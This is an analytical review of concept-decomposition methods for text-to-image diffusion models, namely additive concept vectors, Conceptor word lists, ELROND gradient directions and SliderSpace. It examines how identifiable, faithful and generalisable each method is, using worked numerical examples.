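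For a user who wants a green building, the additive vector for "green house" is better than the encoder's own embedding, but it is wrong as a prediction of that embedding. An image can therefore show exactly the requested concepts even though its embedding is far from the one the encoder would have produced. The same could be true of the blond girl with blue eyes.

Trager and colleagues also found that additive vectors preserve much of the information CLIP uses to classify pictures. On MIT-States, where each photograph is labelled with an attribute and an object, they replaced 28,175 embeddings of pairs with 360 vectors for single words. The share of pictures with both parts of the label right rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. On a second dataset, UT Zappos, it fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. But they computed the vectors by averaging over every pairing, so neither result measures performance on combinations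 missing from the fit.

The gap can be measured directly, because a text encoder can encode any combination of concepts. For example, one could encode "a blond girl with blue eyes on horseback" and compare the result with the sum of the concept vectors. El Harzli and colleagues present only images as evidence. They report neither this kind of comparison nor the reconstruction error for the fitted prompts.

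### Swaps are safer than removals

Even a perfectly additive encoder would leave some edits undetermined. Suppose that every prompt names exactly one hair colour and one eye colour. The following two sets of concept vectors then fit the table equally well:

| Concept | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Brown hair | (2, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Blond hair | (5, 0) | (6, 1) |
| Black eyes | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
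| Blue eyes | (0, 4) | (−1, 3) |

The second solution adds (1, 1) to both hair vectors and subtracts it from both eye vectors. These changes cancel out in any prompt with one hair concept and one eye concept, so both solutions give the same three fitted embeddings and the same prediction of (5, 4) for the fourth pairing. The difference between blond and brown is also (3, 0) in both solutions, so the effect of a swap does not depend on which one training finds.

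Removing a concept gives different results in the two solutions. Taking "brown hair" out of a prompt with brown hair and blue eyes leaves (0, 4) in the first solution and (−1, 3) in the second. These results differ by (1, 1), but any other vector could take its place, so removal could leave any vector. The result the user gets depends on the random starting values and the course of training.

Trager and colleagues restore a unique answer by requiring the vectors within each group to add up to zero, with a separate mean vector for what all prompts share. Removing the hair vector then gives the average of the listed hair colours rather than leaving hair colour open. For example, the prompt with brown hair and blue eyes becomes (3.5, 4), halfway between brown and blond.

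The problem disappears if the fitting data include prompts without the concept. If some prompts describe a girl holding a gun and otherwise identical prompts describe her holding nothing, the difference between them determines the vector for "gun", and removing it is as well defined as a swap. El Harzli and colleagues describe their prompts as containing different subsets of the concepts, which allows for this but doesn't establish it. All six printed starting prompts contain one hair colour, one eye colour and one object. The four removals shown all take away the gun, so whether they are well defined depends on whether enough of the fitting prompts had no object. This could be checked from the prompt list, because a removal is determined exactly when some weighted sum of rows in the prompt-by-concept table has a one for that concept and zeros for all the others.

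### Words that change places

The method ties each concept vector to fixed token positions, and El Harzli and colleagues describe no step for aligning matching words across prompts. The printed prompts show that this matters more for some concepts than for others. The hair colour is always the second word and the eye colour always the fifth, but "gun" is the nineteenth, twentieth or twenty-first, depending on whether the girl is on a boat, in the street or at a bar, and on whether she wears a "cap" or a "baseball cap".

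For an additive model, such shifts are interactions. Replacing the gun with a coffee changes the numbers at the nineteenth position in a prompt about a boat, but changes them much less in a prompt about a bar, where that position holds the word "holding". The regression averages over these cases and places a diluted version of the object at several positions. Object swaps should therefore be less accurate than hair swaps, even if the encoder represents both concepts equally simply. Leakage between words, discussed above for T5, adds further interactions that lining up the words would not remove.

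Hair colour may have a smaller version of the same problem. If the encoder splits "brune" into more pieces than "blond", every later word moves by one position, and the hair vector has to reproduce that shift as well. It can do so only on average, because the later words differ from prompt to prompt.

### What the images show

In the main test, El Harzli and colleagues took prompts with brown hair and blue eyes and swapped the brown hair for blond. The fitting data contained no girl with blond hair and blue eyes in the situations these prompts described. They inspected more than 50 of the resulting images, and all had the right hair colour.

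The wording "in situations" allows blond hair and blue eyes to occur together elsewhere in the data, and one of the printed starting prompts describes a blond girl with blue eyes in a car. Since edits start from fitted prompts, the pair was probably in the fitting data. Only the combination of hair, eyes and setting, for example on horseback or on a boat, would then be new. This is an easier test than a pair absent from the fitting data, because the regression has already taken some of the effect of blond hair with blue eyes into account.

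A perfect score on some 50 images also leaves room for failures. If the true failure rate is p and the images are independent, the chance of 50 successes in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% at

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

so with 95% confidence (one-sided) the failure rate is below about 5.8%. That would be a good result for an editing method. But it assumes independent images, and El Harzli and colleagues do not state how many prompts and seeds they used. If the images came from only five prompts, and each prompt either always worked or always failed, there would be just five independent trials. The same calculation would then allow a failure rate of up to 45%.

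The authors judged the images themselves, apparently without a second rater or a comparison method. Hair colour is easy to judge, so they probably made few errors. A more serious question is how often the hair would have changed without a correct "blond" vector. Zeroing "brune hair" already removes the instruction to draw brown hair, and the generator might draw blond hair by default on a girl with blue eyes. The paper's figures include swaps in both directions, which a single default cannot explain, but the authors do not report how the 50 images were divided between the two directions.

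El Harzli and colleagues acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case, in which the concept is readily accessible in the embedding by linear means. Its fixed place near the start of the sentence is another reason to think the case is easy. El Harzli and colleagues also acknowledge that the edits sometimes change other parts of the image.

Some of these unwanted changes may come from the reconstruction rather than the swap. The new embedding is a sum of concept vectors, so it lacks whatever that sum failed to capture in the original prompt. If the original embedding is (2.3, 4.1) and its reconstruction is (2, 4), swapping brown for blond gives (5, 4), and the remainder of (0.3, 0.1) is lost. Makelov and colleagues' formula starts from the original vector and would give (5.3, 4.1). It requires nothing extra and would keep the remainder, though some of that may belong to the old hair colour.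 Comparing the image from the unedited reconstruction with the original image would show how much of the unwanted change comes from losing the remainder. El Harzli and colleagues do not state which of these two images their "before" pictures show.

Other changes could come from the concept vectors. The printed prompts vary in shirt colour and headgear, which are not among the fourteen named concepts. If these details have no vectors of their own, and blue t-shirts are more common in prompts about bars, the vector for "bar" will include part of the effect of "blue t-shirt", so inserting a bar will also make the shirt bluer.

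Apart from hair colour, the evidence is a handful of examples. The figures contain thirteen edits: five hair swaps, four removals of the gun, two insertions of a coffee and two swaps that bring in a Coca-Cola. Several are chained, as in the bar scene, where the edits remove the gun, insert a coffee and then replace the coffee with a Coca-Cola. These chains are a more varied test than hair colour alone, but the paper gives no success rate for them.

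### The authors' case and the limits they state

El Harzli and colleagues find the result encouraging because their method needed only 1,500 prompts, ten numbers per concept and one graphics card. Kamenetsky and colleagues' unsupervised SAE, by comparison, needed 12 million prompts. In El Harzli and colleagues' method, the computation per training step grows only in proportion to the number of concepts and the block size, and the edits require no change to the generator and no optimisation while it makes the image. They expect that more prompts, with the concepts in more varied combinations, would separate the concepts more cleanly.

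If the encoder were exactly additive within this family, ten well-chosen prompts would determine every swap among the fourteen named concepts, so the small number of prompts is not very remarkable. It is encouraging that the generator could produce the requested hair colour from sums of fixed vectors fitted to entire embeddings of 1.3 million numbers. The method does not guarantee this, so the result suggests that, for this attribute and sentence pattern, the encoder is close enough to additive for the generator to produce the requested colour.

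More varied combinations should help, as the authors expect, but mainly by averaging over interactions, since an additive model has no terms for them. A larger vocabulary would make this harder, because the number of vectors to fit grows in proportion to the number of concepts, while the number of pairs that could interact grows roughly with its square. Fourteen concepts form 91 pairs, some of which can never occur together, while 1,000 concepts form 499,500.

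El Harzli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can edit only concepts on the predefined list and cannot discover new ones. Writing and labelling that list takes human work and may not extend easily to thousands of attributes, although language models could do some of it. They also note that they tested only one kind of representation in one model, ran no large experiments and made no comparison with established editing methods. They describe their results as evidence that the approach is sound and do not claim that its edits match the state of the art.

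They add that an encoder would let them test the method on inputs unrelated to the training examples. Without one, an edit has to start from a fitted prompt or a new combination of the listed concepts. One could still add the difference between "blond" and "brune" to the embedding of any other prompt, if the hair colour is in the same position in that prompt. The paper does not include that experiment.

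## Rewriting one concept as a weighted list of words

El Harzli and colleagues need a list of concepts before they can fit a decomposition. Conceptor, which Chefer and colleagues presented in 2023 and published at ICLR in 2024, instead finds the parts by optimisation. Given a concept such as "painter", it searches the text encoder's vocabulary for words whose weighted sum can replace "painter" in the prompt. The result is a list of words such as "Monet", "Picasso", "paint" and "brushes", each with a weight.

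Chefer and colleagues knew of no earlier work on how text-to-image diffusion models represent concepts, so they adapted three criteria from research on explaining other networks. A decomposition should be meaningful, so that people can understand each part. It should be faithful, which they define as reproducing the features of the concept's images and producing images from the same distribution. It should also be robust, so that the result does not depend on the choice of training images or random starting values.

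### From 100 images to 50 words

The procedure imitates the generator's own training.

1. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates 100 images from one prompt, for example "a photo of a painter".
2. CLIP ranks the tokens in the vocabulary by their similarity to the mean of these images. The top 5,000 become the dictionary.
3. A small two-layer network f reads the vector wᵢ of each token and returns a weight f(wᵢ), which cannot be negative. The weighted sum of all 5,000 vectors is a pseudo-token, w_all.
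4. The software adds random noise to the images, and the generator predicts this noise from the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the pseudo-token. Training adjusts f to improve the prediction and leaves the generator and the text encoder unchanged.
5. The 50 tokens with the largest weights form the final pseudo-token, w*.

With ε for the added noise and ε̂ for the prediction, the loss is

L = ‖ε − ε̂‖² + 0.001 · (1 − cos(w*, w_all))

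averaged over images, noise and time steps. The second term is the sparsity loss. It keeps the sum of the top 50 words pointing in nearly the same direction as the sum of all 5,000, so that little changes when the other 4,950 drop out.

Training takes at most 500 steps, with six images per step. Every 50 steps, Conceptor generates 20 validation images with the current pseudo-token. It then selects the version whose images have the highest CLIP similarity to images of the original concept.

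Conceptor sums these word vectors at the encoder's input, before the encoder mixes information between tokens. El Harzli and colleagues add concept vectors at the encoder's output.

The example command in Chefer and colleagues' published code also removes the concept's own word from the dictionary. Otherwise, the best decomposition of "dog" could be "dog" with a weight of one. Removing the word makes the list more informative, but it also forces the method to express the concept as a mixture of other words, whether or not the model represents it that way.

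### How well the list reproduces the images

Chefer and colleagues tested 188 concepts: ten object classes, 28 professions, ten emotions, ten actions, 30 elaborate prompts such as "impression of Japanese serenity", and 100 random entries from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. For each concept, they generated images from 100 test seeds, once with the original word and once with its replacement. They compared the pairs by CLIP similarity and LPIPS, a perceptual distance for which lower is better, and computed the FID over the images of all concepts together.

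| Method | CLIP similarity | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptor | 86.2 | 0.44 | 9.8 |
| Principal component analysis | 83.0 | 0.53 | 19.8 |
| K-means | 82.5 | 0.53 | 21.3 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 80.0 | 0.53 | 21.6 |
| PEZ | 79.1 | 0.56 | 18.2 |
| BLIP-2, one caption | 78.7 | 0.57 | 23.7 |
| BLIP-2, weighted caption words | 66.3 | 0.60 | 46.6 |

PEZ searches for a prompt made of real tokens that reproduces a set of images, and BLIP-2 is a captioning model. The three classical methods work on the generator's internal activations instead of its vocabulary. Chefer and colleagues had to adapt these methods from image classifiers, so the scores may not be the best the methods can reach.

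The most impressive result is the FID of 9.8, which is close to the 7.1 between two sets of original images generated from the training and test seeds. But this figure pools all 188 concepts and can hide errors in individual ones. The average FID per concept is 109.5, which is hard to interpret because each value is computed from only 100 images, as the authors acknowledge. The CLIP similarity also varies widely across concepts, with a standard deviation of 8.3.

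Conceptor may have had a slight advantage in the tests. The example command uses seed 2 for the validation images, and the paper's appendix gives 2 as the test seed for the classical baselines. If the main tests also used seed 2, some test images may have helped to choose the training step. The effect should be small because there were only ten steps to choose from.

To test whether the lists are meaningful, Chefer and colleagues showed people six images of a concept and three descriptions of it, and asked which description best captured the features in the images. People chose Conceptor's description in 70% of 160 answers, the BLIP-2 caption in 26.9% and PEZ's description in 3.1%. Because the question was about the images, people would choose a good description of them whether or not the generator relies on the words in it.

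A list of words can be easy to understand even when the images it produces are poor. Chefer and colleagues applied Conceptor to photographs of a particular dog, a toy sloth and a toy monster. The reconstructions got worse as the objects became less familiar to the model, but the words still made sense. The list for the sloth, for example, included "plush", "fluffy" and "knitted".

### What the small network contributes

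Conceptor depends heavily on the network that assigns the weights. On the 28 professions, the full method has a CLIP similarity of 87.0, which falls to 78.0 if training adjusts the weights directly. Other changes lower the score less, to 80.3 without the sparsity loss, 82.9 with ten words instead of 50, and 85.6 with 100. Taking the 50 words closest to the mean image gives 80.1.

Chefer and colleagues explain that the network uses the meaning in CLIP's word vectors, whereas training the weights directly means adjusting thousands of unrelated numbers. This seems right, but it affects how to read the lists. Directly trained weights can take any values that the network could produce, so using the network cannot make better answers possible. Its advantage must come from which answer training reaches in 500 steps and which words remain after the cut to 50.

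A small network of this kind tends to give similar weights to words with similar vectors. If "Mozart" receives a large weight, "Brahms" probably will too. The list for "composer" contains Schubert, Beethoven, Chopin, Mozart, Brahms and Wagner, and Chefer and colleagues take such lists as a sign that the model represents some concepts mostly by famous examples. They may be right, but such a network would also tend to select composers as a group once any one of them proved useful.

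### Which words come back in a refit

Chefer and colleagues note that many sets of weights give the same pseudo-token. The vectors of Stable Diffusion 2.1's encoder have 1,024 numbers, so with 5,000 words there are at least 3,976 independent ways to change the weights without changing the sum, ignoring the rule against negative weights. Two different lists of only 50 words will rarely have exactly the same sum, but the method only requires the images to be similar.

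Chefer and colleagues still expected the network and the sparsity loss to make the result stable. To test this, they generated two more sets of training images for each concept, refitted the decomposition to each set from new starting values, and counted how many of the original top words recurred.

| | Top 10 | Top 25 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete concepts | 80.3% | 70.7% | 57.9% |
| Abstract concepts | 72.0% | 63.8% | 51.3% |

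According to the appendix, each figure is the average of the original list's overlaps with the two refits. The main text describes these words as preserved across all choices of training set, but the number common to all three lists can be smaller than this average. If the average overlap is a out of k words, the number common to all three lies between 2a − k and a. This range is 6.1 to 8.0 for the top ten words of concrete concepts and 1.3 to 25.7 for the top 50 words of abstract concepts. The true number is probably well above the minimum, since words with large weights are more likely to recur in both refits.

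Two random lists of ten words from a dictionary of 5,000 would share only 0.02 words on average, so the overlap is far above chance. But random lists are a weak baseline, because all three fits use the same prompt and CLIP's filter should select nearly the same 5,000 words each time. The 50 words closest to the mean image would presumably also recur often, although they reproduce the images less well. This kind of stability, which researchers also measure for SAEs, shows that the procedure gives repeatable results. It is weaker evidence that the word lists describe the model, because a bias in the procedure would also repeat.

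Changing the procedure is a harder test. In one appendix, Chefer and colleagues replaced the noise-prediction loss with one that compares the images using CLIP. In another, they refitted Conceptor on Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose text encoder was trained on different data and produces vectors of 768 numbers. They printed the first few words of each list.

| Concept | Original loss | CLIP loss | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
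|---|---|---|---|
| Painter | Monet, Picasso, paint, Impressionism, artist, studio, brushes, sketching | Monet, painter, Picasso, watercolor, Impressionism, photographing, painting | painting, watercolor, sketch, studio, pastels, artist, canvas, ladders, oilpainting, brush |
| Bird | teal, beak, brown, stripped, dove, quail, sparrow, hummingbird, finch | kingfisher, bunting, bluebird, starling, magpie, finch, parrot, jays | avian, birdie, jay, phoebe, pilgrim, blackbird, hummingbird, whistler, peregrine, cardinals |

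Chefer and colleagues conclude from the first comparison that the method is insensitive to the choice of loss. The lists for "painter" support this, since both include Monet, Picasso and Impressionism. But the printed lists for "bird" share only "finch", and those for "marketplace colors of Marrakech" share only "spices". The complete lists may share more, and most of the words for "bird" at least belong to the same category. Still, the claim holds much better for a list's general theme than for its words. The comparison is also slightly flawed, because "painter" appears in its own list under the CLIP loss, which suggests that run kept the concept's word in the dictionary.

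The results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 are also mixed. The list for "president" is still mostly former American presidents, which supports the idea that famous examples matter in both models, but the printed list for "painter" contains no artists. The two models may differ, or fitting could have produced a list with or without artists in either one. One printed list per concept for each model is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

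### Another input with the same output

The strongest claim is that the lists are faithful to the model's representation of a concept. Chefer and colleagues define faithfulness as a match between images, and the results are good by that definition. But a match between images provides little information about the word originally in the prompt.

In a second test, Chefer and colleagues took 100 test images per concept, added noise at every time step and measured how well the generator predicted the noise with different tokens in the prompt. The generator did better with the pseudo-token than with the concept's own word, and better still with a third token trained without having to be a sum of words.

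They give two reasons for this. First, the original word produced each image from one particular starting noise, so it may not be the best word for removing other noise from that image. Second, the optimisation searches a continuous space much larger than the set of existing words. They conclude that the pseudo-token has learned additional features, including style, that help with denoising. When they added noise to a picture of a nurse and then removed it, denoising with the original word sometimes introduced a hat, a face mask or black-and-white tones, while denoising with the pseudo-token kept the picture as it was.

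The larger search space could yield a better token only if the original word was not already the best. With an ideal generator and no guidance, the original word would be the best, because the original prompt would give the lowest possible average error on the images generated from it. Stable Diffusion is not ideal, and Chefer and colleagues generated their images with classifier-free guidance at a strength of 7.5, which the training loss does not include. The pseudo-token may therefore have learned some of the typical look of guided images as well as the concept.

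Chefer and colleagues emphasise that the pseudo-token is a different vector from the original word's. The list decomposes the pseudo-token exactly because the pseudo-token is constructed as the sum of the words in the list, but the original vector may not have the same parts.

A small example shows why equal output is not enough. Suppose each word vector has three numbers, and the image for the prompt "a photo of a …" depends only on the first two. Let the vector for "painter" be (3, 4, 5).

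- Monet (1, 2, 0) plus brushes (2, 2, 1) gives (3, 4, 1).
- Studio (3, 0, 0) plus canvas (0, 4, 2) gives (3, 4, 2).

Both sums produce exactly the same images as "painter", so the images support both lists equally. Someone who found only one list might conclude that the model represents painters through Monet if it was the first, or through their workplace if it was the second. Both replacements could fail in another prompt where the third number does matter.

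Chefer and colleagues' word-removal experiments have the same limit. To find which words matter for a single image, their method removes one word at a time from the list, regenerates the image from the same seed, and permanently drops the word if CLIP rates the two images as nearly identical. Of 100 images of a painter, 67 needed the name of at least one famous artist. Without these names, the painting in the picture changed completely or disappeared.

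This is good evidence that the pseudo-token relies on artists' names. But the prompt "a photo of a painter" contains no artists' names to remove, so showing that the original word relies on them would require intervening on its own vector or on what the generator computes from it. That is still a reasonable hypothesis about the model, and it is more plausible because Monet and Picasso also appear under the CLIP loss.

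The argument matters most in the search for social bias. In the list for "opera singer", the words "obese" and "overweight" have a visible effect, and lowering their weights changes the singers in the images. Chefer and colleagues see a further advantage in lists revealing associations that are not necessarily visible, such as a religious group in the list for "journalist". But the images are the only evidence connecting a list to the model. If a word has no visible effect, it may be in the list because of the dictionary, the network or chance, and the method cannot determine which.

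### Words whose effect depends on the list

Chefer and colleagues also report that a word can have a different effect in the list than it has alone. This limitation makes even the pseudo-token's own list harder to interpret. For example, "link" alone produces the video-game character Link, but increasing its weight in the list for "bridge" adds a solid connection between the two sides. They found something similar for "coconut" in the list for "palm tree".

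This is possible even though the words are combined by addition, because the encoder and the generator respond non-linearly to the sum. Suppose a painting appears in the picture only when some quantity exceeds 2, and "Monet" contributes 1.5 to it and "brushes" contributes 1. Together the words produce a painting, but removing either one makes it disappear, so each seems to be responsible for the whole effect. The weights are therefore not shares of the image, and a word's effect in one list does not predict its effect in another.

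When Conceptor analyses a single image, the order in which it removes words can also affect the result. If two words can substitute for each other, the procedure removes whichever it tests first, and the other then appears essential.

Chefer and colleagues see an advantage in this dependence on context. Every entry in the dictionary is a single token, so a phrase such as "palm tree" cannot be an entry. But if the other words can change what a token contributes, a list of single tokens may still express a complex idea like "elegance on a plate". This helps with reproducing images, but it also means that a token may not keep its meaning from one concept to the next, and interactions of this kind make concept vectors fail in new combinations.

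### The learned token in other sentences

All the measurements above use images generated from new seeds, and the denoising test also uses new noise, but the prompt is still "a photo of a" plus the pseudo-token. This is the easiest level of generalisation. Replacing "painter" with its weighted list in "a painter asleep on a train" would be a much better test of whether the two are equivalent inputs to the encoder.

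One later paper, *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), comes close to this test. It uses Conceptor's method to build tokens for models fine-tuned to forget a concept, and reports that the tokens carry over to other prompts, seeds and fine-tuned models. It does not claim that the directions it found are unique.

Research on learned tokens that are not sums of words suggests that the test is worth running. The standard method, *textual inversion*, finds a new, unrestricted token vector that reproduces a few given pictures. *Compositional Inversion for Stable Diffusion Models* (2023) attributes the method's failures in longer prompts to tokens that lie outside the normal range of word vectors and combine poorly with other concepts. *Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined a learned token whose vector was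 more than 50 times as long as the average vector for an ordinary attribute.

Two pseudo-words that work about equally well in a short fixed sentence can differ clearly in a longer one. *Zero-Shot Composed Image Retrieval with Textual Inversion* (2023) compares ways of learning a pseudo-word for a picture, and tests them with CLIP image search. When the pseudo-word follows "a photo of", the original picture comes first in 99.72% of searches for a version without regularisation (an extra constraint during training) and in 99.81% for the full version. When the pseudo-word is used in a caption that asks for a change to the picture, the correct result comes first in 19.30% of searches for the version without regularisation and in 23.54% for the full version. The experiment does not test image generation, but its short sentence is almost the same as Conceptor's.

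Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Concept Mining in Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, rate textual inversion, which learns a token for a concept, high for consistency with the prompt and low for fidelity to the example pictures. They compare it with methods such as DreamBooth, which retrain the generator and can damage its response to other words.

Conceptor's tokens might generalise better than unrestricted ones, because they are sums of real word embeddings with no negative weights. But nothing in the loss limits the length of the resulting vector, and a mixture of 50 words may still be unlike any single word the encoder was trained on.

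The token cannot be used in a model with a different text encoder. One could keep the words and weights and apply them to the new encoder's vectors, but Chefer and colleagues instead fitted a new list for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their experiment shows that the procedure works on a second model, but it doesn't test whether a decomposition found in one model holds in another.

### What later methods decompose instead

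Later methods have moved away from a separate word list for every concept. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses SAEs on the generator's activations. The same dictionary applies to many images, and the entries active at the first step can help predict the layout of the finished picture. This addresses part of the problem with Conceptor, because the entries come from the model's internal computation rather than from a replacement for its input. Using activations also fits the finding by Li and colleagues that a prompt's meaning does not stay at the tokens that first encode it.

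Unlike the work above, *CusConcept* (2024) splits a concept into visual parts with the aim of generating good images of each, and produces related words only as a by-product. For that purpose, it matters less whether the parts match the model's internal division of the concept.

Claims have also become more careful, at least in some work. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) presents GRACE, a method that writes the image embeddings of models like CLIP in terms of concepts from a vocabulary. GRACE's results agree with human judgements better than those of earlier methods, which the paper takes as a strong indication that the model has a concept-based structure. The paper adds that the vocabulary may lack some concepts, and that it has not established a causal relation between the decomposition and the model's behaviour.

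## Finding directions without labels and moving them between models

Conceptor searches for words that can replace "painter" in a prompt. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) instead finds directions in the conditioning by using variation in the details a prompt leaves open. For example, "A picture of a cat" does not specify the breed, colour or pose, so these vary with the random starting noise. The method needs no list of concepts or labelled prompts, but the directions come without names, so someone has to look at edited pictures to see what each one does.

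### Gradients between images of one prompt

For each concept, the generator makes 10,000 images from the template "A picture of" plus the concept's name. The method takes two of them, adds noise to the first and lets the generator predict the clean image. The loss is the squared distance between this prediction and the second image:

L = ‖f_t(c, z_t⁽ⁱ⁾) − z₀⁽ʲ⁾‖²

Here c is the conditioning, z_t⁽ⁱ⁾ is the latent of image i with noise added up to time t, f_t is the generator's prediction of the clean latent, and z₀⁽ʲ⁾ is the latent of image j. The method uses this loss only to compute a gradient with respect to the vector at the concept's own token, without training anything. The negative gradient is the direction in which a small change to the vector brings the prediction closer to image j fastest.

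By the chain rule, the gradient is

g = 2Jᵀ(f_t − z₀⁽ʲ⁾)

where the matrix J describes how strongly each number in the predicted image responds to each number in the token vector. Differences between the images that the token cannot influence therefore drop out.

Suppose the token vector has three numbers and the image has two. The first image number changes by 2 for each unit of the first token number, the second image number changes by 0.1 for each unit of the second token number, and the third token number has no effect. If image j exceeds the prediction by 1 in both numbers, the negative gradient is (4, 0.2, 0), but the change that would produce image j is (0.5, 10, 0). The gradient is correctly zero for the third token number, but it is far larger for the first than for the second because the image is more sensitive to the first.

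In large generators, Skierś and colleagues compute the gradients only at the highest noise level, where the conditioning has the most influence. Little of image i should remain at that level, so the prediction is probably close to an average cat, and the gradient mostly describes how image j differs from that average.

The main text gives 10,000 gradients per concept, although an appendix recommends 30,000. PCA or an SAE then decomposes the gradients. The main experiments use SDXL and a distilled version of it. SDXL is a larger Stable Diffusion model with two CLIP encoders, whose token vectors together have 2,048 numbers. For the five concepts measured (car, cat, dog, monster and person), PCA finds between 65 and 95 directions. The SAE has 2,048 entries, of which 32 are active at a time and between 1,425 and 1,880 are in use.

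An edit adds a direction d to the token's vector e:

e′ = e + λd

The strength λ is 40 in most of the experiments and 60 for "person".

The number of SAE directions is a poor measure of how many attributes the generator distinguishes, because it also depends on the size of the dictionary. For "monster", enlarging the dictionary from 2,048 to 65,536 entries increased the number in use from 1,497 to 9,228. Skierś and colleagues correctly emphasise that most of the extra entries stayed unused, but the number in use still grew sixfold.

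### A check against known structure

Nobody knows the correct directions for a large generator, so Skierś and colleagues trained a small one on 100,000 images of squares, triangles and circles. Nine numbers specify the shape and its colour, size and position, and a linear map turns them into a conditioning vector with 64 numbers. Squares vary only in colour, which takes three numbers. Triangles also vary in size, and circles in size and position. This design determines the correct subspace (the set of all mixtures of the relevant directions).

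Recall is the share of the correct subspace that the method finds, and precision is the share of the found subspace that is correct.

| Shape | Correct number of directions | Estimated number | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 3 | 3 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Triangle | 4 | 4 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| Circle | 6 | 8 | 0.968 | 0.726 |

Random subspaces of the estimated sizes would have an average recall of 0.05 to 0.13, so the method clearly works here. Precision differs from recall only because of the estimated number of directions. For the circle, precision is 0.968 × 6/8 = 0.726.

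The circle's two surplus directions changed the image six to nine times as much as random directions of the same length. Skierś and colleagues conclude that these two directions are a real feature of the trained generator, which had not learned the data perfectly. This is plausible because training used only a nine-dimensional part of the 64-dimensional space and did not constrain how the generator responds to directions outside it.

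A method can find the correct subspace without finding the correct concepts. Suppose red is the direction (1, 0) and green is (0, 1). A method that returns (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) scores 1 on both recall and precision, but each of its directions changes both colours. Skierś and colleagues show that single gradients reflect the attributes in which two circles differ, with correlations ranging from 0.37 for green to 0.74 for horizontal position. They do not report whether PCA or the SAE then separates colour from size and position.

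Experiments with the toy generator also cannot show whether directions carry over to new subjects, because its linear map gives "larger" the same direction for triangles and circles. In a text encoder, the direction for "larger" may be quite different for a cat and a car.

In large models, the subspace changes little when it is refitted. Skierś and colleagues drew two independent sets of 5,000 images for a concept, computed 25,000 gradients from each and compared the PCA subspaces. On average, one subspace covered 93% of the other, compared with about 4% expected by chance. Both fits used the same sentence, so the result shows that new noise hardly matters but leaves open whether new wording would give the same directions. Because the comparison was between whole subspaces, it also doesn't show whether the individual directions recur.

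### Why random directions are easy to beat

As a control in large models, Skierś and colleagues compared the discovered directions with random ones of the same length. For each concept, they generated 2,000 pairs of images with and without the edit and measured the difference with DreamSim, a perceptual distance. For all five concepts, the discovered directions changed the image about three times as much as the random ones. For "cat", the distances were 0.230 and 0.068.

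Random directions are a weak baseline in a large space. PCA finds 77 directions for "cat" in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so on average only 77/2,048, or 3.8%, of a random vector's squared length falls within them. A random vector of length 40 therefore has a component of only about 8 in the subspace to which the image is thought to respond, while a discovered direction of the same length lies entirely within it. If only this component affected the image, and the change were proportional to its length, random vectors would have 19% of the effect of discovered ones. The measured figure is 30%, so these assumptions don't fully hold.

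The method is also designed to select sensitive directions, because J multiplies every gradient. The control confirms that this selection worked, but it would give the same result if each direction were an arbitrary mixture of breed, pose and fur colour.

Other controls would be harder to beat:

- *Directions found for another concept.* If the directions for "car" change cats as much as the directions for "cat" do, the method has found general sensitivities of the generator, not the structure of one concept.
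- *Random mixtures of the discovered directions.* These stay inside the sensitive subspace. If people find them as easy to name as the originals, the particular axes that PCA or the SAE chose have no special status.
- *Gradients towards unrelated images.* One could compute the gradients at "cat" with pictures of cars as the targets. If PCA returned much the same subspace, the directions would depend more on J than on how cats vary.
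- *Differences between ordinary prompts.* The vector at "cat" in "a picture of a wet cat" minus the one in "a picture of a cat" is a direction that real text produces. It is a fairer opponent than a vector that no sentence would ever give.

Skierś and colleagues rule out the trivial explanation that the edits mostly change the background or style. They had a vision-language model compare 300 pairs of images per method. It labelled the concept's own attributes as the main difference in 96.7% of pairs for PCA and 97.7% for the SAE. Directions that mix a cat's attributes arbitrarily would presumably also do well on this test.

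All these measurements use the prompt that supplied the gradients. The evidence for other prompts is a set of pictures generated from a prompt that mentions both a monster and a car, with a separate direction applied to each. Some of these edits change only the intended subject, but at high strength an edit to one can also change the other, as the leakage between tokens described above would suggest.

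### Axes from an outside model

The main method that ELROND competes with takes its directions from another model. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, generate about 5,000 images from one prompt, compute their CLIP embeddings and apply PCA to these. For each resulting axis v, they then train an adapter, a small addition to the generator's weights, with the loss

L = 1 − cos(Δφ, v)

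where Δφ is the change that the adapter causes in the image's CLIP embedding. A user can turn each adapter up or down like a slider. This changes the generator instead of the conditioning, so it does not decompose the conditioning at all.

The axes also depend on the outside model. Gandikota and colleagues replaced CLIP with DINO-v2, a network trained on images alone, and got similar results overall, though the two models had different strengths for different concepts. They found finer facial attributes with FaceNet, a face recognition network. They acknowledge that the sliders inherit the encoder's biases.

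Skierś and colleagues argue that CLIP organises images differently from how the generator does. They moved SDXL's conditioning in equal steps from one prompt to another, for example from "Person" to "Old person", and tracked the CLIP embeddings of the resulting images. Over 700 such paths, the cosine similarity between consecutive steps averaged −0.47, where a straight line would give 1. They take this as evidence that the paths are strongly curved.

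The cosine between neighbouring steps suggests noise more than curvature. On a smooth curve, neighbouring steps point in nearly the same direction, so their cosine is positive. If each embedding is instead a fixed point plus independent noise, the noise at each point is added to the step before it and subtracted from the step after it, which gives a cosine of about −0.5. Changing the encoder does change the sliders, so the general objection to outside encoders still stands, but these paths provide little evidence for it.

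ELROND also relies partly on outside models. Skierś and colleagues chose its loss and noise level by checking which settings gave images closest to the targets according to DreamSim, CLIP and DINO. But the directions come from the generator's own response, which is an advantage if the aim is to describe the generator.

With equal computing time, ELROND produced more varied images than the other method for four of the five concepts, but those images matched the prompt slightly less well. For the fifth concept, "car", both results were reversed. Increasing the strength within ELROND also increases variety and weakens the match to the prompt, so the two methods may just be making the same trade-off to different degrees.

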